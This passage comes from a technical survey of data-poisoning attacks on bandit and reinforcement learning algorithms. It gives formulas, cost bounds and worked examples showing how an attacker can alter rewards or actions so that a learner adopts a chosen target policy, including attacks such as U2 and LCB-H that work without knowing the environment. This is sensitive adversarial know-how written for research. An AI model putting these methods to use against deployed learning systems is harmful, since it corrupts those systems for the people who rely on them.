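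One of the attacked algorithms was epsilon-greedy, which pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, except in a few rounds when it explores by picking an arm at random. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. The learner then pulls the target arm whenever it is not exploring. In a simulation with two arms, it pulled the worse arm, which was the target, in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

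The other was UCB ("upper confidence bound"). It adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Here the attacker lowers the averages of non-target arms by a chosen extra amount. In a simulation of 10 million rounds, the learner pulled the target arm in all but two.

Both attacks depend on how the learner compares its running averages, and Jun and colleagues left other algorithms open. One of these was Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, then found a single attack that needs neither the algorithm nor the average rewards. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus an allowance for errors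 in the estimate. For any learner whose regret is proportional to $\log T$, the total change is with high probability at most of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^{\dagger}}\Big([\mu_i-\mu_{i^{\dagger}}]^+ + 4\beta(1)\Big)\log T,$$

where $i^{\dagger}$ is the target arm and $\beta(1)$ is the margin of error after a single observation. An attacker who knew the average rewards could do without the $\beta(1)$ term. In Liu and Shroff's simulation with two arms, this term comes to about 1.25, which is more than the gap itself when the arms differ by 1.

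Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such attacks. This conclusion depends on their attacker seeing which arm the learner has pulled before changing the reward, so it can leave the target arm's rewards unchanged. They mention other work in which the attacker must prepare a change for every arm before the learner chooses, and a robust algorithm does exist in that setting.

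The allowance for errors shrinks as the attacker gathers data, so the averages the learner sees drift over time, and a regret guarantee proved for fixed averages does not necessarily cover drifting ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) deals with learners designed for adversarial bandits, where rewards need not have fixed averages. A no-regret learner in this setting must still, over time, earn nearly as much per round as the best single arm. The paper proves that an attacker can make any such learner pull the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than $T$. It also proves that no attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can achieve this with a total change that grows more slowly than that of the paper's own attack.

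### What the attacker assumes about the learner

All of these attacks replace knowledge of the algorithm with an assumption about how well it performs. The most common assumption is that its regret grows more slowly than $T$. In a bandit, dividing the regret by the margin gives the number of departures directly. With several states, one departure can also affect what the learner earns later. For learners that maximize their average reward per step, Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) prove that

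$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]\le\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]+2\,\|V^{\pi^{\dagger}}\|_{\infty}\Big).$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any policy differing from the target policy in exactly one state spends in that state. $V^{\pi^{\dagger}}$ measures how much more or less than average the learner can expect to earn from each state onwards. This second term does not grow with $T$, so in a long attack the outcome depends on the regret.

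For learners that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues assume directly that the number of suboptimal steps grows more slowly than $T$, as Lemma 4.1 requires. In 2021 they added that any learner with sublinear regret also meets this condition, so the two assumptions cover much the same algorithms.

Learners that use deep neural networks usually come with no such proof. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore make the looser assumption that an efficient learner takes actions close to the best ones for most of its training. They define a distance $d$ between two actions. If the learner chooses from a list, $d$ is 0 when the actions are the same and 1 when they differ. If actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, $d$ is the distance between them divided by the largest possible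 distance. Formally, the assumption is that, with probability at least $1-p$, the learner's average distance from the best action over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$, for some small $\delta$ and $p$.

Suppose the target policy is optimal in the poisoned environment, the learner meets the assumption there, and the attacker changes each reward by at most $\Delta$ times the action's distance from the target action. Xu and Singh prove that the learner's average distance from the target actions is then at most $\delta+p$, and the total change to the rewards is at most $(\delta+p)\,T\,\Delta$. This is weaker than a sublinear bound, because it doesn't guarantee that the average change per step shrinks with longer training. If $\delta$ is 0.05, $p$ is 0.01 and $\Delta$ is 1, the bound on the total change is 60,000 units over a million steps.

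Xu and Singh's attack subtracts $\Delta\cdot d(a,\pi^{\dagger}(s))$ from the reward, with the same $\Delta$ everywhere. The attacker can apply it without knowing any rewards, but has to choose a large enough $\Delta$. Jun and colleagues had already analysed the bandit version, which succeeds if the constant exceeds the largest gap and fails if it is smaller. On the news site the largest gap is 0.4. An attacker who subtracted only 0.3 would leave the best article with an apparent reward of 0.6, still above the target's 0.5. The learner would keep showing the best article, even with the attacker subtracting 0.3 in almost every round.

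The assumption about the learner is also hard to check directly. Xu and Singh argue that algorithms are designed to find good actions and that most of them usually select the action that looks best. They treat the success of their experiments as indirect support. The published version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), still relies on this assumption. Indirect support is reasonable for a claim about algorithms that people use because they work, but it does not identify in advance the environments in which a given algorithm will do well.

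The guarantees of sublinear cost don't cover some learners, such as one that never stops exploring at random. In simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues, a learner with a constant rate of exploration departed from the target policy less and less often at first, but then its average rate of departure levelled off, and so did the average cost. Such a learner is still vulnerable. If the news site's algorithm picked an article at random in 3% of rounds and otherwise showed the one that looked best, it would make non-target pulls in about 2% of rounds. The attack would cost about 70 units per 10,000 rounds for as long as it lasted.

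A learner that learns badly is much harder to steer with little tampering. One that always picked articles at random would make non-target pulls in two thirds of rounds whatever the attacker did, though it would also be useless to the site. The guarantees may also not cover a learner in the short run. With a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ and a margin of 0.1, the limit on non-target pulls after 100 rounds is 100, which does not guarantee that the learner will pull the target arm even once.

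### What knowing the learner adds

An attacker who does know the algorithm can sometimes do better, as UCB shows. Its bonus for an arm it has pulled $N$ times is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$ in round $t$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Once the attacker has pushed the arm's average well below the target's, the learner returns only when the bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. If the attacker keeps the average at least $\Delta_0$ below the target's, Jun and colleagues show that with high probability the learner pulls the arm at most

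$$2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times. With a noise level of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, that is about 106 pulls if $\Delta_0$ is 0.1, and about 14 if it is 0.3. Suppose the arm really pays 1 more than the target. The deeper cut raises the price of each pull from about 1.1 to 1.3, but lowers the total from about 116 to 18, leaving aside the allowance for errors in the estimates.

An attacker who knows $T$ can choose $\Delta_0$ to make the total change to the rewards proportional to $\sqrt{\log T}$ instead of $\log T$. When $T$ grows from ten thousand to a hundred million, $\log T$ doubles while $\sqrt{\log T}$ grows by about 41%. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do as well without knowing $T$. Zuo found such an attack in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), and also proved the first lower bound on the total change needed to attack a bandit algorithm.

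| Attack | Learner | Algorithm known? | Growth of total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, oracle attack with a fixed margin | Any with regret of order $\log T$ | No | $\log T$ |
| Jun and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy with decreasing exploration | Yes | $\log T$ |
| Jun and colleagues, $T$ unknown | UCB | Yes | $\log T$ |
| Jun and colleagues, $T$ known | UCB | Yes | $\sqrt{\log T}$ |
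| Zuo, $T$ unknown | UCB | Yes | $\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Liu and Shroff | Any with regret of order $\log T$ | No | $\log T$ |

Constant factors also affect how much an attacker must change the rewards. Liu and Shroff compared their attack with those of Jun and colleagues over 100,000 rounds. Against epsilon-greedy, their attack changed the rewards by slightly more in total than the attack designed for that algorithm, and against UCB it changed them by much more.

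However, not all of the saving on UCB comes from knowing the exact algorithm. In an appendix, Jun and colleagues calculate that the oracle attack can also reach $\sqrt{\log T}$ if the attacker chooses the margin well. To do this, the attacker must know $T$ and that the learner's non-target pulls fall with the square of the margin, as they do for UCB and similar algorithms. The best margin also grows with $T$, which is impossible when rewards have a lower limit, as clicks do.

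The biggest advantage claimed so far for knowing the learner comes from a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects one entry after each step. They compare non-adaptive attacks, which change a reward based only on the state and the action, with adaptive attacks, which also use the current table. The attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues described here are non-adaptive. Xu and Singh's "adaptive target attack" is also non-adaptive in this sense, because its penalties are fixed. Liu and Shroff's attack adapts only to what the attacker has learned about the environment.

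An adaptive attack can be exponentially faster than a non-adaptive one, for example in a corridor of 20 rooms. In each of the first 19 rooms, the learner can walk on to the next room or go back to the start. In the last room, it can press a red or a green button, and either returns it to the start. The attacker wants the learner to go back from each of the first 19 rooms, and to press the red button if it ever reaches the last one. A non-adaptive attack has to make going back the better choice in all 19 rooms, so the learner reaches the buttons only by accident. Even if the learner tossed a coin in every room, it would take about a million steps on average to reach the last room, and each additional room would double that number.

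An attacker who can read the table doesn't have to wait for this. They can reward the learner for walking on until the table favors walking on in every room, and then teach the learner to press the red button. They can then make going back the preferred action, one room at a time, starting with the room farthest from the entrance so that the learner can still reach the remaining rooms.

Whether this is a large advantage depends on what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues count the rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target anywhere. Rakhsha and colleagues note that this count does not include the total change in rewards. In the corridor, the table has to be right even about a room the learner hardly ever enters. The non-adaptive attack would be enough for an attacker who counts only actual departures from the target policy, since a learner that never reaches the last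 room can't press the wrong button there. For that attacker, luring the learner down the corridor would only add departures. Teaching the learner about the last room matters if someone may later start it there.

The fast attack needs larger single changes and a target that matters in only a few states. Its advantage also depends partly on how the learner explores. Even under a non-adaptive attack, a learner that deliberately seeks out rarely visited rooms would reach the buttons much sooner than one that explores at random. An attacker who cannot read the learner's table might still get part of the benefit by watching its actions, because a learner that usually walks on in a given room probably has a table that favors doing so.

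## How can an attacker cope with an unknown environment?

To calculate the right penalty for an action, an attacker needs to know the action's reward and which state it leads to. An attacker who starts without this information has to learn it by watching the learner. But a good learner seldom repeats an action once it has found that the reward is low, so the attacker sees few examples of the consequences. With several states, the attacker also needs to know what rewards the learner would get later under the target policy, which an untrained learner does not follow.

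Two attacks can cope with an unknown environment, and both come with proofs. U2, which poisons rewards, uses a few learners to explore the environment and then attacks the rest. LCB-H, which poisons actions, works on a single learner and gathers its data during the attack.

### Coin flips that make learners explore

In U2, an attack that Rakhsha and colleagues presented in 2021, the attacker faces a long series of learners that train one after another on the same task, each for $T$ steps. While the first few train, the attacker replaces every reward with a 0 or 1 chosen with equal probability, whatever the state or action. These learners explore the environment, but only the attacker sees the true rewards.

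When every action has an average reward of 0.5, all policies are equally good, but the learner can only find this out by trying the actions. If it already knew, it could pick a policy at random and stay with it, and this approach might not work.

The three articles on the earlier news site average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 clicks per showing, but under the coin flips each appears to average 0.5. Consider two other sites where the second article averages slightly more than 0.5 or slightly less, and the others average exactly 0.5. A competent algorithm has to choose the second article on one of these sites and avoid it on the other. If it showed that article only a few times, its data would look much the same on all three sites, so it would tend to make the same choice on each and often be wrong on one of the two new sites. An algorithm that is rarely wrong must therefore show the second article often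 enough to tell the sites apart, including under the coin flips.

Lemma 5.1 of the paper turns this into a number. Suppose that with probability at least $1-\beta$ the learner finds a policy within $\alpha$ of the best one. Let $g(s,a)$ be the smallest share of time that any policy choosing $a$ in state $s$ spends in that state. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at least

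$$\frac{g(s,a)^2}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{0.02\,\big(\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}\big)^2}{\log\frac{8}{\delta}+1.34\,\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}}$$

times. In a bandit $g$ is 1. If the site's algorithm comes within 0.01 of the best article in 999 runs out of 1,000, it shows any given article at least 314 times with probability at least 5/6. An algorithm twice as accurate, with $\alpha=0.005$, would show it at least four times as often. So a better learner gives the attacker more data.

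This argument depends on the coin's randomness. If every article gave a reward of exactly 0.5 each time, showing an article once could be enough to distinguish it from one that gave exactly 0.51, and the proof would guarantee only that one showing.

The conditions on the learner, $\alpha<\mu_{\min}/(2\sqrt2)$ and $\beta<1/(8SA)$, also come from the argument. In the imagined environments, the coin for action $a$ in state $s$ lands heads with probability $\tfrac12\pm\alpha/g(s,a)$. The proof requires the shift $\alpha/g(s,a)$ to be smaller than $1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.35. The condition on $\alpha$ ensures this because $g(s,a)$ is never below $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest share of time any policy spends in any state. The condition on $\beta$ lets the lemma cover all $SA$ state-action pairs at once. If each pair falls short with probability at most $\delta=1/(2SA)$, then at least half the time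 none of them does. The lemma requires $\delta$ to be at least $4\beta$, which limits $\beta$ to $1/(8SA)$.

With several states, the guarantee can be very weak. If there are 10 states and 4 actions, $g$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\delta$ is 1/80, the formula gives about 0.5, so the attacker is guaranteed only one visit per learner. A real learner would probably make far more, since the proof has to hold even for the learner that makes the fewest visits while still meeting the conditions.

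The lemma may also be useful outside the study of attacks. Some researchers want learners that explore an environment before they have a task, so that the data can be used for any later task. According to Rakhsha and colleagues, earlier work had left open whether this requires special algorithms. Their proof shows that any no-regret learner will explore this way if its rewards are coin flips.

### A penalty that works in every plausible environment

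After each exploring learner, the attacker computes the average observed reward $\hat R(s,a)$ and the observed frequencies of the next states $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. These estimates will be slightly wrong, so the attacker keeps a confidence set, which contains every environment compatible with the data. An environment with rewards $\tilde R$ and transitions $\tilde P$ belongs to the set if, for every state and action,

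$$|\tilde R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|\le\frac{u}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},\qquad \|\tilde P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\le\frac{w}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of observations, and the double bars add up the differences over all possible next states. The constants are

$$u=\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\tfrac{2SAL}{p}},\qquad w=\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2SAL}{p}+2S\log 2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $L$ the number of learners and $p$ a failure probability that the attacker chooses. With probability at least $1-p$, the true environment is in every set the attacker builds.

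Suppose 1,000 learners will train on the news site, and the attacker chooses a $p$ of 0.05. A click is either 0 or 1, so a noise level of 0.5 is large enough. The attacker then needs about 2,340 showings of each article to estimate its average to within 0.05. Eight learners would supply enough if each showed every article 314 times.

The attacker now looks for penalties that make the target policy the best by the margin $\varepsilon$ in every environment in the set. The smallest sufficient penalty in a known environment grows with the value of the non-target action and shrinks with the value of the target policy. It is therefore safe to assume the highest plausible value for the non-target action and the lowest for the target policy:

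$$\hat\Delta(s,a)=\Big[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}_{\text{high}}(s,a)-V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\text{low}}(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}_{\text{low}}(s)}\,\Big]^+ .$$

On the news site, the attacker wants the third article's average reward to beat each of the others by 0.1. An attacker who knew the averages would subtract 0.5 from the first article's reward and 0.2 from the second's. Suppose instead that the attacker knows each average only to within 0.05, and that the estimates are exactly right. The first article's average could be as high as 0.95 and the third's as low as 0.45, so the first article's penalty becomes $0.95-0.45+0.1=0.6$. The second's becomes $0.65-0.45+0.1=0.3$. Each penalty has risen by 0.1, the sum of the two possible errors. If the attacker had overestimated the first two averages and underestimated the third, each by 0.05, the penalties would have risen by 0.2.

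A fully informed attacker would use these penalties for a margin of 0.2, so with a regret of at most 50 the changes again total at most 150 units. The uninformed attacker cannot know this in advance and can be sure only of a margin of 0.1, which allows up to 500 showings and 300 units of change, compared with the informed attacker's bound of 250 units for the same margin.

When there are several states, errors add up over time. The learner in the earlier example earns 1 per step by staying in A and 2 by staying in B, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the right penalty for moving from A to B is 10. Suppose the attacker knows the transitions exactly but each reward only to within 0.05. Moving to B could then be worth as much as $0.05+0.9\times20.5=18.5$, and staying in A as little as 9.5. The difference between these values, plus the margin of 2, gives a penalty of 11. An error of 0.05 per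 reward raises the penalty by 1 because the learner's decision depends on rewards far into the future.

If the transitions are uncertain as well, the attacker can find $V_{\text{low}}$ by a standard method called robust policy evaluation. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

$$v_{i+1}(s)=\min_{r}\,r+\gamma\,\min_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,v_i(s'),$$

where $r$ and $P$ range over the plausible rewards and transitions for the target action. The values settle at the worst plausible case. Replacing the minima with maxima gives the best case, from which the attacker calculates $Q_{\text{high}}$. For $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the attacker runs the same procedure on an artificial task that pays 1 in state $s$ and 0 everywhere else, since the value of that task measures the time spent in $s$.

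### When to stop exploring, and what U2 costs

An attacker who stops the coin flips early has to use large penalties on all the remaining learners. One who continues for longer pays more for exploration. U2 leaves this choice to a number $m$, the most by which any penalty may exceed the one an informed attacker would use. Exploration ends once, for every state and action,

$$2\hat e_Q+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}+e_\mu}\le m,\qquad \hat e_Q=\frac{2u+2\gamma\hat R_{\text{range}}w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N_{\min}}}.$$

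Here $\hat e_Q$ bounds the error in the values, $e_\mu$ bounds the error in the share of time, $\hat R_{\text{range}}$ is the widest plausible spread of rewards, and $N_{\min}$ is the number of times the least observed pair was seen. The attacker can calculate everything in this condition from the data, without knowing the true penalties or the learner's $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On the news site, an attacker who knows every average to within 0.05 could stop with $m=0.2$. Halving $m$ would take four times as many observations.

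Theorem 4.1 gives the total cost. With probability at least $1-4p$,

$$\text{Cost}(T,L)\le\frac{k_0}{L}\Big(\|R\|_\infty+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2k_0T}{p}}+1+\lambda\Big)+\big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T,\varepsilon,p/L)}{T}.$$

As before, the cost is an average per step and includes the charge $\lambda$ for departures. The first term comes from exploration. At most $k_0$ learners receive coin flips, and in each of their steps the attacker may have to change the reward by up to the largest average reward plus an allowance for noise and 1 for the coin. Since $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, this term shrinks towards zero as more learners arrive. The second term is the informed attacker's bound with $m$ added to the largest penalty, and it shrinks as each learner trains for longer.

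On the news site, a coin flip differs from the true click half the time, so each exploring learner adds about 5,000 units to the attack cost over 10,000 rounds, ignoring $\lambda$. The eight exploring learners add about 40,000 units, and the other 992 add at most 300 each on average. The total for all 1,000 learners is therefore at most about 337,600 units, compared with a bound of 250,000 for an informed attacker. With only 20 learners, exploration would account for most of the total.

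The attacker needs far more data when the environment has several states. One example has 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a noise level of 1, rewards that differ by at most 1, and again 1,000 learners and a $p$ of 0.05. For $m=1$, the stopping rule requires at least 20 million observations of every pair of state and action. This would take 800 million steps even if the learners spread their visits evenly. If each learner trained for a million steps, more than 800 of the 1,000 would have to train on coin flips. If the attacker accepted penalties up to 5 units too large, about 33 learners would be enough. The proof that an attacker loses little by not knowing the environment therefore applies when there are very many learners or the attacker does not mind using much larger penalties than necessary.

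The theorem does not help an attacker who faces a single learner, because the exploration term does not shrink when $L$ is 1. Such an attacker could try to switch from coin flips to penalties partway through training. But the learner's guarantees assume that the average rewards stay the same throughout, and a learner that has spent half its training on coin flips may be slow to respond to the change.

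An attacker who has watched many learners before the attack can skip the exploration. For this case, Rakhsha and colleagues prove a bound in which the extra penalty depends on $N_{\min}$, the number of records of the rarest action in the rarest state. Because ordinary learners leave few records of bad actions, old records are less useful than their length suggests.

Rakhsha and colleagues report no experiments with U2, so they have not measured how many learners the attack would need in practice. They think an attacker could do better by moving gradually from exploration to attack. The attacker could treat each learner as a single pull in a bandit whose arms are all the possible ways of setting the rewards. The attack would then be a learning problem itself, in which the attacker searches for the arm with the lowest attack cost.

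### Finding the worst action while the attack is under way

Liu and Lai consider one learner that trains for many episodes of $H$ steps. The attacker can replace the learner's actions but not its rewards. Liu and Lai begin with an attacker who knows the environment.

The simplest plan would be to swap two actions, carrying out the target action whenever the learner chooses the best one, and vice versa. This makes the target policy look optimal to the learner. But the attacker has to intervene every time the learner chooses the target action, so the number of interventions grows in proportion to the number of steps. The learner also receives as much reward as before, because the attacker replaces each target action it chooses with the best one.

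A cheaper plan leaves target actions alone. When the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the worst action with probability $q$ and with the target action otherwise. "Worst" here means the action with the lowest value if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Liu and Lai call this the $\alpha$-portion attack, with $\alpha$ in place of $q$. To the learner, every non-target action now appears to be worth

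$$(1-q)\,V_h^{\dagger}(s)+q\,\min_{a'}Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a'),$$

which is less than $V_h^{\dagger}(s)$, the value of the target action, as long as the target action is not itself the worst. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest gap between the target action and the worst one over all states and steps. Each departure then costs the learner at least $q\Delta_{\min}$, and if $\mathcal R(T)$ is a bound on its regret,

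$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}]\le\mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}]\le\frac{\mathcal R(T)}{q\,\Delta_{\min}}.$$

The attacker intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy, so the cost cannot exceed the loss. An informed attacker does best with $q=1$, which means always swapping in the worst action.

On the news site, this attacker could not promote the third article, because it is the worst. To promote the second, the attacker shows the third whenever the algorithm picks the first or the third. Both then appear to have an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the target. If the algorithm's regret is 50, it picks an article other than the target at most $50/0.1=500$ times on average.

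An attacker who starts without knowing the environment does not know which action is the worst. LCB-H finds out by keeping a running estimate $\hat Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)$ for each action and subtracting a margin of error to get a lower confidence bound:

$$L_h(s,a)=\hat Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)-\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}.$$

$N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the environment has received action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $e$ is about 2.718. To swap in a bad action, the attacker picks the non-target action with the lowest bound. An untried action has a bound of minus infinity, so the attacker tries every non-target action at least once. After that, an action has the lowest bound either because it has done badly or because the attacker has tried it too few times to rule it out as the worst. The bandit algorithm UCB does the reverse, adding a bonus to rarely tried arms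 and picking the arm with the highest total.

On the news site, with 10,000 rounds and a $p$ of 0.05, the margin of error after $N$ showings is $\sqrt{28/N}$. The attacker may have to show the best article up to about 175 times before the margin drops to 0.4 and the article's lower bound reaches 0.5. After that, the attacker will always swap in the worst article, provided the estimates are roughly right. Until then, some of the algorithm's non-target choices bring in 0.9 clicks on average, which makes it more likely to depart from the target. The learner loses little in this phase, which mostly hurts the attacker.

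### Why the attacker swaps in a bad action only once in $H$ times

The estimates must measure an action's value assuming the learner follows the target policy afterwards, which it rarely does early in training. In LCB-H, when the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker can replace its action with the target action, and the environment responds as if the learner had chosen it. If the environment receives only target actions after step $h$, the rest of the episode is a valid sample of the target policy.

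However, such episodes are too rare in the data because the attacker sometimes swapped in a bad action. LCB-H corrects for this by importance weighting, which counts the underrepresented cases more heavily. At each step, the weight is 1 if the learner chose the target action, $1/(1-q)$ if it departed and the attacker restored the target action, and 0 if the attacker swapped in a bad one. The attacker multiplies the rewards after step $h$ by the product of the weights for those steps. With $q=0.1$, nine out of ten departures get a weight of 10/9 and the tenth gets 0, so the average weight is 1 and the estimate is right on average.

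The estimate can still vary a great deal from one episode to the next. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the learner departs from the target policy at every step. With $q=0.5$, the attacker restores all nine actions after the first step in only one episode out of 512, and that episode gets a weight of 512. The estimate would be useless until many such episodes had occurred. With $q=1$, the attacker never restores anything and learns nothing about the target policy from this learner.

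Liu and Lai therefore set $q=1/H$. The product of the weights is then at most

$$\Big(1-\frac1H\Big)^{-(H-1)}\le e,$$

however long the episodes are. For 10 steps the largest product is 2.58, and the attacker restores all nine later actions in 39% of episodes. The disadvantage is that the learner is punished for only one departure in ten, so non-target actions look only slightly worse than the target. The bound on departures rises by a factor of $H$.

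### What the proof of LCB-H guarantees

Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-4p$,

$$\text{Cost}\le\text{Loss}\le\frac{H\big(\mathcal R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p)\,\mathcal R(T)}\big)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

The first term is the corresponding bound for an informed attacker who also uses $q=1/H$. The second term comes from having to find the worst actions. It grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so its share of the steps becomes negligible in a long enough attack.

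The theorem needs a target policy that avoids the worst action in every state, so that $\Delta_{\min}$ is positive, and a learner with small dynamic regret, which $\mathcal R(T)$ bounds. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed policy, but during this attack the best policy can change. On the news site, the algorithm might pick the third article early on and receive the clicks of the first, which the attacker is trying out as a replacement. For a while the third article seems to pay 0.9, and later it pays 0.5. Dynamic regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode:

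$$\text{D-Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_{\pi}W_k(\pi)-W_k(\pi^k)\Big),$$

where $W_k(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in episode $k$'s version of the poisoned environment, and $\pi^k$ is the policy the learner follows in that episode. The attacker's swaps settle down as the estimates improve, so it is plausible that many learners keep up, but Liu and Lai assume this for learners in general.

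Liu and Lai drop the assumption for one algorithm, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the estimated values of rarely tried actions. UCB-H was designed for environments that stay the same, but they prove directly that LCB-H can steer it with an attack cost and loss that grow with $\log T$. The largest term in this bound contains $H^{10}$, whereas Theorem 2 would give $H^7$ if UCB-H had a dynamic-regret guarantee as good as its ordinary one. With episodes of 10 steps, the shifting environment therefore makes the bound a thousand times larger.

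### How the guarantee compares with the simulation

The constants in Theorem 2 are large too. Liu and Lai tested the attack in an environment with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps, over a billion episodes. That makes $10^{10}$ steps. If the gap $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.05, the exploration term alone is

$$\frac{307\times10\times5\times10^4\times\log(2\times10^{13})}{0.1^2}\approx4.7\times10^{11},$$

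or 47 times the number of steps taken. Since a learner cannot depart from the target policy more often than it acts, the bound rules nothing out at this scale. A gap of 0.5 would still leave it at $1.9\times10^{10}$. With a gap of 0.1, the exploration term drops below the number of steps only after about 530 billion steps. The theorem describes what happens in the very long run, and the evidence that the attack works sooner comes from the simulation.

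The 10 states form a ring, and each action moves the learner up to two places left or right or leaves it in place. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 1 and otherwise takes the learner to a random place nearby. The average rewards range from 0.2 to 0.8. Liu and Lai attacked UCB-H and two other algorithms with regret guarantees, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH. In all three cases, cost and loss grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and LCB-H did almost as well as the informed attack. A second test, in a small maze where the target policy avoids a profitable shortcut, gave similar results.

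The informed attack in this comparison also used $q=1/H$. An attacker who knows the environment doesn't need to restore target actions and could use $q=1$, for which the bound is ten times lower. The simulation therefore shows that finding the worst actions adds little to the attack cost, but it doesn't measure how much is added by the cautious swapping that makes the search possible. A billion episodes is also a lot of practice for such a small task. On average, the environment received each action in each state, at each step of the episode, 20 million times.

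### Large environments and single learners

Both U2 and LCB-H keep separate estimates for every state and action, which is impossible if an action is, say, the angle of a steering wheel. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, adapt LCB-H to such cases. Their attack, LCBT, divides the range of actions into two halves and keeps splitting the parts that look worst, so that it examines closely only the region where the worst action probably lies. It also divides the states into $M$ groups and treats those in a group alike. The attacker accepts any action close enough to the target. For $K$ episodes, the cost is at most of order

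$$\mathcal R(T)+MH^3K^{E}\log(MT),$$

where $E$ is less than 1. The conditions are much like those of LCB-H. The best policy within the accepted range must beat the worst action in every state, the groups of states must be small compared with that gap, and the learner must have small dynamic regret.

LCBT always swaps in the action it estimates to be worst and never restores the target action, so its weights are only 0 and 1, and no larger weights offset the zeros. If the learner departs from the target actions later in an episode, the estimate counts the rewards after the current step as zero. The estimates should therefore be too low until the learner mostly follows the target actions, which casts some doubt on the claim that they are right on average.

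The attack still did well in most of the tests. Luo and colleagues used two algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, to train learners to control a slider on a rail and a vehicle on a plane, and measured how often the trained learner's action was close enough to the target. For the slider, it was close enough about 99% of the time with both algorithms. For the vehicle, it was close enough about 99% of the time with TD3, but only 71% to 73% with DDPG. An attacker who knew the environment did little better against DDPG, with 77% to 84%, so most of that shortfall probably came from the learner rather than the attacker's ignorance.

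In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a reward-poisoning attack that needs only one learner. They assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features of each state and action. For the first $T_1$ of $T$ episodes, the attacker gives rewards that make the target policy attractive, so the learner follows it and the attacker collects data on the policy's true rewards. Because actions share features, these data also help the attacker estimate the value of non-target actions. The attacker then restores the true rewards for target actions, apart from a temporary correction to ease the change, and penalizes the others.

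U2's coin flips produce data on everything, while this attack looks mainly where the learner will eventually end up. Leaving out factors that depend on the environment, its cost is at most of order

$$T_1+\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}.$$

A longer first stage improves the estimates, which reduces the last term, but it raises the other two terms. The best compromise is a $T_1$ of about $\sqrt T$, which gives a cost of order $T^{3/4}$. For 100 million episodes, the first stage would last about 10,000 episodes and the cost would be on the order of a million units.

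Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the environment's rewards and transitions. Their proof covers only learners like UCRL2, which estimate the environment and plan for the most favorable version that fits the data. It also assumes that the first stage succeeds and that suitable penalties exist. If the attack's checks fail, the attacker learns only that this method has not worked with the data so far.

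## Can more power to tamper make up for missing knowledge?

U2 and LCB-H both depend on estimates because a U2 attacker can change rewards but not where an action leads, and an LCB-H attacker can swap actions but not set rewards. An attacker who can change both rewards and actions hardly needs estimates. When the learner departs from the target policy, this attacker sends the environment the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes this mixed attack for a single learner. It also shows that if rewards have fixed limits, an attacker who can change only rewards or only actions may fail even with full knowledge of the environment.

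### One learner whose rewards have limits

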